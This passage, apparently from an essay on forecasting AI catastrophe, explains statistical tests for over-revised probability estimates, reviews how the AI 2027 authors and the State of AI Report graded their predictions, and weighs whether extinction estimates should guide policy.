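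The quantity *p*(1 − *p*) measures uncertainty. It is largest at 50% and zero when the forecaster is sure. The equation therefore means that the expected squared change in the estimate equals the expected fall in uncertainty. When we add these up over a series of revisions, the intermediate terms cancel. Uncertainty can't fall below zero, so the expected total of the squared changes can't exceed the starting value of *p*(1 − *p*). It equals that value if the forecaster eventually learns the answer.

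Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone waiting to see whether two coins will both land heads. The probability starts at 25%. If the first coin shows tails, it drops to zero and stays there, so the squared changes total 1/16. If the first coin shows heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to either zero or 100%, so they total 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

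The table gives an invented history of someone's estimate of AI catastrophe by 2100.

| Year | Estimate | Squared change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10% | – | – |
| 2023 | 20% | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 2024 | 8% | 0.0144 | 0.0244 |
| 2025 | 25% | 0.0289 | 0.0533 |
| 2026 | 10% | 0.0225 | 0.0758 |

At a starting estimate of 10%, the expected total until the answer is known is at most 0.09. This person's total reached 84% of that in four years, and they are exactly as uncertain as at the beginning. But 0.09 limits the average, so a coherent forecaster will sometimes exceed it by a lot. A catastrophe without warning would take the estimate from 10% to 100% and add 0.81 at once. The limit on the average implies only that the total has at most a 5% chance of reaching 1.8. At the rate in the table, reaching 1.8 would take about 95 years, and the question closes before then.

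Augenblick and Rabin derive a lower cut-off, 2.69 instead of 5 for a starting estimate of 50%, but it is still very cautious when applied to a single history of estimates. They also prove that no single history can show that someone moved too little. A person who has said 10% every year since 2022 may be stubborn, or may have seen no evidence that justified a change.

Betting detects regular swings more easily than adding up squared changes does. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay considers someone who alternates between 20% and 30%. An estimate of 20% should have at most a 2/3 chance of rising to 30%, and an estimate of 30% at most a 7/8 chance of falling back to 20%, so ten full cycles should happen less than 0.5% of the time. Yet the squared changes over those ten cycles add up to only 0.20, barely above the limit of 0.16 on their expected total. In the invented history, an opponent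 who had announced a plan to bet on a rise whenever the estimate was 10% or lower, and on a fall whenever it was 20% or higher, would have multiplied the stake by 8.6. That isn't conclusive, but four more years of the same swings would bring the multiple to 74.

The movement test works better on many forecast histories at once. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to over three thousand forecasters who answered nearly 300 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' probabilities moved about 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and people who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Prices on the sports betting exchange Betfair showed almost no excess movement after very rapid fluctuations were removed. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend the test only when the squared changes add up to at least 3. Reaching that total takes about 33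 questions that start at 10% and run until their answers are known, or about 2,500 that start at 0.12%.

Excess movement in an estimate may come mostly from small pieces of news. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A forecaster who follows AI news every day could therefore revise too much after each product launch and too little after a finding that justifies a large change.

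### What a quiet period should do

People who think a catastrophe unlikely should usually expect to become less worried over time, since they expect the evidence to support them. But Carlsmith describes an exception, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat, and there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will tell you so. You will probably see no sign, and your risk will then rise to 10%, although you still expect to survive. Similarly, a sceptic who thinks powerful AI is likely but probably safe can expect to grow somewhat more worried as the technology approaches, and then less worried once it has arrived and done no harm. But in the example, seeing no sign only justifies a rise from 8% to 10%, so a person who jumped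 to 50% would need another reason.

The estimate has to come down as the danger passes. Another reader of the essay gives the example of a 1% risk each year until 2050 and none afterwards. At the end of 2026, the total chance of catastrophe is 21%. After ten years without a catastrophe, it is 13%, and at the end of 2050 it is zero. More generally, if the total risk is *p* and *w* of it falls within a certain period, then the estimate after surviving that period, with no other news, should be (*p* − *w*)/(1 − *w*).

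Some forecasters have recently given estimates for very short periods. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a disaster in six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Suppose a reader takes this as 10% and puts the risk of such a disaster by 2100 at 30%. If the six months pass without one, the reader's estimate should fall to 20/90, or about 22%. "Reasonable chance" doesn't specify a number, so nobody can calculate how far Christiano's own estimate should fall.

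A forecaster can avoid the reduction by moving the danger period forward each time it ends. If someone always gives a 10% chance of disaster in the next six months, 14 and a half years would have to pass without one before a run that long became less than 5% likely, assuming the forecasts were right. Moving the period can be justified, because the danger depends on what AI systems can do, not on the date. If companies take two years longer than expected to automate AI research, two years without a disaster are little evidence about what will happen when they succeed. It is therefore better to define the period by an event, for example as the first two years after a company automates its research, and to forecast the date of that event separately.

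### How AI 2027's authors graded themselves

The best-documented self-audit concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. It describes how AI systems might take over programming and then AI research, and reach superintelligence in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario with events up to the end of 2025. Their method is to write a detailed scenario, wait, estimate how fast the world is moving relative to it, and adjust the forecast to match. They concluded that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

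That figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo weighted the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly growing as expected. They considered computing power less informative than direct measures of ability, so they grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. If each prediction had counted equally, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. They published both results and explained their choice, but they were judging their own work.

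The accuracy of the individual predictions varied widely. The scenario predicted that AI systems would go from 72% to 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Progress on METR's time horizon was 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' original model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph they had published, which contained an error.

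The hardest item to grade was uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research. After publication, a METR trial found that programmers worked more slowly with AI tools from early 2025. The AI Futures Project then lowered its estimate of uplift at the scenario's starting point. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was close to its original figure for the start, so uplift scored only 17%. In a discussion with readers, the group said this was arguably too harsh, because there had been real progress during the year.

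Suppose a forecaster estimates in April that uplift is 1.3 and predicts that it will reach 1.5 by December. In December, the forecaster estimates that uplift is 1.3, but also that it was really 1.1 in April. Uplift has then not risen at all from the original baseline, but it has risen by the predicted 0.2 from the corrected one. Grading against the original baseline is more useful for predicting when uplift will reach a given level, because it takes into account that uplift started lower than the forecaster thought, while grading against the corrected baseline is a better guide to the speed of change. An auditor should publish both grades, because a forecaster who can pick the baseline afterwards can nearly always find a flattering one.

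In the August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the grade from 65% to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as a working figure. They also changed what they were grading. They dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and estimated uplift separately for public and internal systems. The largest error was now in a prediction of how many people would name AI as an important problem in a particular survey. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than the survey suggested. That may be true, but they might not have looked for a better measure if the survey had matched their prediction. With so many changes, outsiders can't tell how much of the rise to 75% came from faster progress.

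Grading the descriptive passages was more subjective. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of them to be on pace, and admitted that one was already true when they wrote it. Readers pointed out that a prediction of "frequent" model updates didn't specify how frequent. Another reader objected to counting stronger safety classifications at OpenAI and Anthropic as confirmation that AI is useful for bioweapons, because Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out the need for a stronger classification.

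### Longer timelines, then much shorter ones

The group's predicted dates for certain AI milestones moved later during 2025 and then earlier during 2026. In the table, an automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI.

| Date of forecast | Forecast |
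|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | His median for the same milestone is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | He gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported the change in April. The much larger one in November followed a METR study of Anthropic. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026), METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and estimated that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That implies AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put this five months ahead of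 *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4% in even the fastest version of the forecasters' model.

The two tests of revisions can't be applied directly to the table, because it contains dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that an expected value can swing back and forth by any amount without breaking the rule, unless the auditor knows how widely the possible values are spread. A median date has a similar weakness, since it can jump by years when only a little probability has moved. The tests work on the probability that a milestone will arrive by a fixed date. If a forecaster had given a 25% chance in August to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, a rise to 60% in November would have had up to a 42% chance of happening, which isn't suspicious. The speed-up to which the model had given a less than 4% chance is much stronger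 evidence that something was wrong with the model. Lifland and colleagues examined several explanations but could not settle on one.

The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the new forecasts were moving in the right direction but should have done so months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for some time, and he asked what people had expected METR to find. This is Carlsmith's objection to predictable updates. Forecasters could have answered it by writing down, before METR reported, the speed-up they expected it to find and how they would respond to a higher or lower figure.

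Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence behind the revision. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's study as commercially sensitive. Naam, a critic who preferred different data, used figures from inside OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and found that AI could handle much shorter tasks in real work than *AI 2027* had projected. At OpenAI, he writes, the gap grew between June and October. By his measure, the world was well behind the scenario in the same month that another measure put it five months ahead.

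### Two other public scorecards

In the audits of *AI 2027*, the forecasters themselves chose what to grade. Outsiders have graded *Situational Awareness*, an essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Two years later, one of them judged eight of its predictions and found three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade, but Chinese ones were only about three to six months behind the leading models.

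This scorecard lists in advance what would change each verdict. For example, the verdict on the prediction about open models would go back to "open" if those models fell more than about 18 months behind for two generations in a row. This makes it harder for the grader to defend a verdict indefinitely, though the first verdict still required judgment. The grader admitted that Aschenbrenner was right on a narrower reading, in which only the very best models stay private.

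The annual State of AI Report (2026) has the longest record. It makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later, publishing a reason for each verdict and leaving the original wording unchanged. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The success rate is 48% if only hits count and 57% if a partial success counts as half. The 2025 predictions produced two hits, five partials and three misses, so the gap between the two rates was much larger, at 20% and 45%. The report grades its own predictions and advises readers to treat the partials "with appropriate suspicion".

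Many missed predictions got the direction right but the date wrong. In 2018, the report predicted that the US-China trade war would explicitly include access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers. That was a miss in 2019, but chips were central to US export controls by 2022. With a fixed deadline, the authors can't claim success whenever the event finally happens.

The predictions carry no probabilities, which leaves a large gap in the record. A 48% success rate would be excellent for events that had a 10% chance and poor for events that had a 70% chance. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes the forecast that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for purchases by AI agents, but gives no probability for it, so nobody will be able to tell from the outcome whether the authors were overconfident.

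### An audit, step by step

A forecaster could combine the best parts of these examples as follows.

1. Write down the estimate, the exact outcome, the deadline, and whether the number assumes new precautions or a slowdown in AI development.
2. Choose a few cruxes, give each a probability and two conditional estimates, and check that the conditional estimates average to the present one.
3. Divide the risk between periods, if possible by stage of AI development, and calculate what the estimate should be after each period passes safely.
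4. Fix the measures, their starting values and their weights before any results arrive. Name someone else to grade them, and state what would reverse a verdict.
5. Record the estimate just before and just after each answer. Give a reason, with a size in percentage points, for any difference from the promised revision.
6. Add up the squared changes and note the largest rise, then combine the results with those from other questions.

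Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Their crux is whether a company will lose control of an AI system for at least a week before the end of 2028. They give this a 25% chance and say they would raise their main estimate to 22% if it happens and lower it to 6% if it doesn't. These numbers pass the first check, because 0.25 × 22% + 0.75 × 6% = 10%.

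The expected squared change is 0.25 × 0.12² + 0.75 × 0.04², or 0.0048. That is about 5% of the 0.09 expected over the whole period, so the forecaster expects this event to settle only a small part of the question. By the first test of revisions, the chance of ever reaching 22% can be as high as 45%. This event accounts for 25 percentage points of that, so other bad news could also raise the estimate to 22%.

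Suppose 2028 ends and no company has lost control of a system. The forecast of that event gets a Brier score of 0.0625, and the main estimate should be 6%. The forecaster instead announces 9%, explaining that AI systems have become more capable than expected. This may be reasonable, since a coherent forecaster at 6% has up to a two-in-three chance of reaching 9% at some point. But the forecaster should say what level of capability they had expected, and the grader should check whether they wrote it down. If the same forecaster ended up at one and a half times the promised estimate after eight such events in a row, their promises would be a poor guide to what they believed, and an opponent who bet on this each time would have multiplied the stake by more than 25.

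Suppose the forecaster does move to 6% and places half of that probability in a danger period between 2029 and 2040. If those years pass safely and there is no other relevant news, the estimate should fall to 3/97, or 3.1%. A forecaster who still says 6% in 2041 has either learned something worrying or changed their mind about when the danger will come, and should record which.

### Weak points of a self-audit

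The choice of measures is probably the most serious problem, because predictions that are easy to grade may have little to do with the danger. *AI 2027* was graded on quantities such as test scores, revenue and computing power. The event in the invented audit at least concerns loss of control, but the forecaster picked that too. Someone who wanted to protect a 10% estimate could choose events that would hardly change it, and then keep every promise. A rival should therefore be allowed to name some of the events.

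Lenient grading is easier to correct, as long as the grader publishes the original wording and the evidence. Readers can then recalculate the result, for example by giving the State of AI Report no credit for predictions graded partly correct. Unconscious bias in a forecaster's inputs is harder to find. In August, Lifland and colleagues said they might have chosen values that confirmed their existing views, although they had tried to choose them before looking at the results. Kokotajlo was struck that three methods gave him nearly the same date for an automated coder. But he had supplied the key numbers for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate people would be.

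Adding conditions to a forecast can also weaken the forecaster's commitment. The AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its forecasts allowed for government action to slow AI, and in August it decided that they would assume development as fast as technically possible. This makes the forecasts clearer, but if governments or companies slow development, a late milestone won't count against the forecast unless someone can estimate how much of the delay the slowdown caused.

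Nobody enforces these promises. A forecaster who breaks one loses only some reputation, and only if someone remembers the promise. A cash deposit could make the promises more binding, but a forecaster who would lose it by departing from the promised 6% might announce 6% while believing 15%. It would be safer to return the deposit to any forecaster who publishes the promised number, the new number and the reason for any difference. Forecasters could then admit that the original promise was a mistake without losing the deposit.

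## Should untested estimates guide public policy?

A government deciding whether to restrict AI can't wait until 2100 to find out whose estimate was right. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should leave extinction estimates out of the decision. They object to governments using such forecasts because governments can force people to obey, but they don't mind researchers making them or companies using them privately.

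### What a state owes the people it restricts

The argument starts from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who names odds for a horse race needn't explain them, but an official who forbids a company to publish an AI model owes an explanation to the company and to everyone who would have used the model. If the official's reason is a probability, the forecaster has to provide that explanation.

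Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster could justify an extinction estimate only with past frequencies, a reliable theory or a record of skill. They consider the proposed reference classes, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, too unlike AI to provide a frequency. They accept calculated asteroid risks, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. They also don't think a good record on ordinary questions shows skill at forecasting extinction. This objection still holds after the correction to their thought experiment about small risks. They found that the reasons forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament were much the same speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent AI.

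In the United States, the duty to justify restrictions is partly legal. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the legal challenges that model licensing and the classification of AI research could face under the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more favourable to forecasts of milestones, such as benchmark scores and economic effects. These events are neither unique nor rare, so a forecaster can build a relevant record. Governments also tend to use such forecasts for less drastic measures, such as preparing for job losses, which need less justification. The difficulty is defining the milestones. In 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would reach "intelligence parity", defined as passing a particular exam, by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought that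 passing the exam would mean little for policy.

They advised governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They opposed restrictions on AI development and thought such restrictions would probably increase the risk.

### From extinction odds to resilience

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. A cost-benefit calculation needs more than a probability, and they think its other inputs are just as uncertain. Nobody can reliably estimate the benefits people lose when a government restricts AI, and it isn't clear how to quantify the harm of violating a liberal principle. They recommend policies that people with very different values can accept, and that do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They also want governments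 to collect better evidence, for example by funding research into how criminals actually use AI.

*AI as Normal Technology* mainly proposes resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory incident reports should be useful however AI develops. The paper admits that another of its proposals, encouraging the release of open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that governments can't separate "speculative" risks from others and give them lower priority.

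In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute had published by May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes justified. But they ask for stronger reasons when a restriction anticipates harm that hasn't occurred, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses normal lawmaking. By this standard, voluntary testing before release needs only a modest justification, while a licensing system that decides which models companies may release needs a very strong one.

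Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI starting to improve itself recursively. Four months later, METR's study of Anthropic made that exception much more relevant. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an OpenAI employee's personal response to the study, supports laws to keep people in control of AI development, but warns that fear of self-improvement could lead to bans on progress in fields such as biomedicine. That dispute concerns a measured speed-up, the kind of evidence Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to a probability of extinction.

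### In defence of the numbers

Supporters of forecasting reply that a government that ignores the numbers still has to judge how likely a disaster is. "Negligible" is also an estimate, but one reader may take it to mean one in a thousand and another one in a billion. On January 28, 2022, President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility". Metaculus forecasters put the probability at 45% that day, up from 34% in mid-December, and at 70% two weeks later. Russia invaded on February 24. The percentages showed that the danger was growing, and people could score them afterwards, unlike "distinct possibility". Scoring for extinction forecasts has to rely on nearer events, but explicit numbers still show how far apart two people are and which events would change their minds.

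The blogger Scott Alexander defends probabilities for one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). If skilled forecasters give a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, an oil trader who relies on such figures will do better over time than one who picks numbers at random. Because the figures are useful in this way, Alexander thinks it's reasonable to call them probabilities. He also argues that a probability doesn't have to convey how much the forecaster knows, since people can ask about that separately. For example, you would give a 50% chance of heads to a fair coin, and also to a biased coin when you don't know which side it favors.

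Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities. They dispute whether the estimates for AI are good enough to guide public policy, and a record on impeachments can't settle that. But Alexander also makes a point that does count against them, which is that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the chance at 50%. Most people find that absurd because they know, for instance, that earlier technologies didn't destroy the world. A low estimate therefore also depends on evidence and judgment, and can be mistaken in the same ways as a high one.

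### Who carries the burden of proof?

A reader commenting on the 2024 essay similarly objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be sure that it is small, or that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already said in a footnote that the burden of proof is "asymmetric". People were using high estimates to argue for limits on freedom, so they had to defend those estimates. Low estimates used to argue for restrictions would deserve the same scrutiny.

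This is a good reply to someone who wants to ban open models because they estimate the risk at 20%. It works less well as a general rule, because a state that allows a dangerous activity exposes people who never agreed to the danger. The law therefore often puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. A drug company, for example, has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. Low estimates can also be used to restrict people. If a national parliament stopped regional governments from regulating AI because it considered the risk negligible, it would be limiting their voters' freedom. The burden of proof should depend on what someone proposes to do and what other people could lose, whether the estimate is high or low.

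Some people state low estimates with extreme confidence. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira interviews the commentator Prakash Narayanan, who puts the risk at "literally zero". Yet he expects AI to begin improving itself within a year, and gives a 5% chance that every human body will be discarded for a silicon one by 2050. Under the rules of probability, no evidence can raise an estimate of exactly zero. An official who abolished safety tests because of this estimate would owe the public at least as good an explanation as one who imposed them because of a 20% estimate. Arvind Narayanan, who does not claim such certainty, told Persuasion in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* that existential threats were among the valid things to worry about and that he welcomed research on them.

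### Probability and confidence

Alexander leaves it to the listener to ask what a number is based on. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, suggest what to ask by separating the probability of a claim from the analyst's confidence, meaning how sound a basis the analyst has for that probability. Confidence can refer to the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, or how much the estimate is likely to change with further study.

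Two American decisions show how the value of waiting can affect whether leaders act on an uncertain estimate. In 2007, the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that a reactor in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme. But analysts couldn't find the rest of the programme, so he reported low confidence. Bush decided not to attack, because his policy required an imminent threat. The reactor was also years away from producing material for a weapon, so waiting carried little risk. In 2011, President Obama had weaker evidence that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. The head of the CIA team put the chance at 95% and the agency's deputy director at 60%. But officials had run out of ways to learn more, and bin Laden might have left at any time, so Obama ordered the raid.

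Friedman and Zeckhauser tested the distinction on 223 national security professionals, who judged a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. In describing these proposals, they varied the probability and each of the three kinds of confidence separately. Each kind of confidence influenced the participants' judgments differently.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite this framework and say that AI extinction estimates do badly on evidence and on the range of opinion. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The remaining kind of confidence, which concerns how much further study would change an estimate, may favour acting sooner. The sceptics and the worried group of 2023 expected one of their best cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between them by 2030. If a few more years of study would leave most of the disagreement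 unresolved, there is less reason to wait than there was in Syria. *Radical Optionality* (2026) makes a related argument that governments should build up expertise now, because doing so takes years. The argument requires only a "real possibility" of transformative AI within a decade.

In standard decision theory, a 5% risk counts the same whether it comes from good evidence or a guess. Friedman and Zeckhauser think the quality of the evidence still matters because many people believe a government shouldn't harm anyone without concrete justification.

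### Deciding with a range

A government can use an imprecise probability, which is a range of values it considers reasonable, instead of a single number. If the same option is best at every value in the range, the government doesn't need to know which value is right.

If the chance of an AI disaster costing $10 trillion is between 0.1% and 10%, a safety measure that reduces that chance by a tenth has an expected benefit of between $1 billion and $100 billion.

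| Cost of the measure | Net benefit if the risk is 0.1% | Net benefit if the risk is 10% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $99.5 billion | Adopt |
| $30 billion | −$29 billion | $70 billion | Depends on the risk |
| $200 billion | −$199 billion | −$100 billion | Reject |

In the first and last cases, the decision is the same at every value in the range, even though its ends differ by a factor of a hundred. The $30 billion measure is worth adopting only if the risk is above 3%. A government that wants to minimize its worst expected loss will adopt the measure, because that loss falls from $1 trillion to $930 billion. A government that requires a benefit at every value in the range will reject it. Choosing between these rules partly means deciding who bears the burden of proof.

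Friedman and Zeckhauser argue elsewhere that a range can always be condensed into a single number. This is true if people can agree how likely each value is. If every value from 0.1% to 10% is equally likely, the average is about 5% and the $30 billion measure passes. If the values are instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that the risk is as likely to be below 1% as above it, the average is 2.1% and the measure fails. People who disagree about the risk will probably also disagree about how to weight the values.

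Because the log score is proper, uncertain forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the second average, 2.1%, which is far below 10%. This answers the 2024 essay's complaint that the score encourages them to report the high end of their range. The same average is also the right number to use in an expected-cost calculation.

Requiring a policy to help even if the risk is negligible is stricter than using the range. At a risk of one in a million, the $0.5 billion measure would bring an expected benefit of only $1 million, so it would need other advantages to pass this test. The same commenter asked whether policies should also have to help if the risk is high. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) calls other efforts at resilience "meaningless if humanity goes extinct" and wants an international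 ban on developing more powerful systems. A range is no use to someone who treats extinction as infinitely bad, because any measure that reduces the risk at all would be worth any finite cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's argument for believing in God.

### The difference between two policies

The table assumes that the measure would remove a tenth of the risk. Most published estimates don't include such a figure, because they are forecasts of what will happen, including whatever governments do. Suppose a forecaster expects governments to act with 90% probability, and puts the risk at 3% if they do and 23% if they don't. The overall estimate is 0.90 × 3% + 0.10 × 23%, or 5%. An official who took 5% to be the risk of doing nothing would understate that risk by a factor of more than four. Another forecaster might also estimate 5% but believe that government action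 would make no difference, whereas the first believes it would lower the risk by 20 percentage points.

In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks the chance would remain "exceptionally high" with realistic policy responses, but doesn't give a number. Those policies would lower the risk by about 10 percentage points if "exceptionally high" means 40%, and by about 35 if it means 15%. A regulator would also need an estimate of the risk with policy responses in place, preferably for a specific policy.

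Comparing a forecast that assumes a rule is adopted with one that assumes it isn't can mislead, because governments are more likely to act when they see danger. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is dangerous. If it is, the risk of catastrophe is 30% without the rule and 20% with it. If AI is harmless, there is no risk. Governments adopt the rule in 90% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. The chance of catastrophe is then about 14% if they adopt the rule and under 1% if they don't, even though the rule reduces the risk if AI is dangerous. Forecasters should therefore imagine the same world with and without the rule, so that its adoption isn't evidence of how dangerous AI is.

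Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk is also a comparison of two policies. They reason that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would create single points of failure and exclude most safety researchers. That could be true whether the overall risk is 0.1% or 10%, so they don't need an extinction estimate. But they do need evidence about the effect of restrictions, and others besides the people restricted are entitled to see it.

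### How nuclear regulators use calculated risks

Nuclear regulators already make decisions using probabilities too small to check against accident records. When the operator of an American plant wants to change its equipment or procedures, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers the calculated effect on the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core. Under its guidance, it treats an increase of less than one in a million as very small and normally rules out an increase of more than one in 100,000. If the probability rose by one in a million at each of the country's roughly 95 reactors, there would be about one extra core-damage accident in 10,000 years.

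The NRC can defend these figures because engineers measure how often pumps, valves and generators fail, and accident precursors provide a further check. The operator has to justify the proposed change, and NRC staff can examine the calculation. Under the guidance, the NRC uses the figures mainly to compare the plant before and after a change, which is the comparison a regulator needs. An error that affects both calculations equally cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, but an error in modelling the change does not.

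Besides using the calculation, the NRC expects the plant to keep several independent barriers and adequate safety margins, and the operator to monitor the effects of the change. An AI regulator could adopt these requirements now, along with the practice of comparing options. It couldn't yet adopt the numerical limits, because no company has a model for calculating whether releasing a new system adds one in a million or one in a thousand to the yearly risk of catastrophe.
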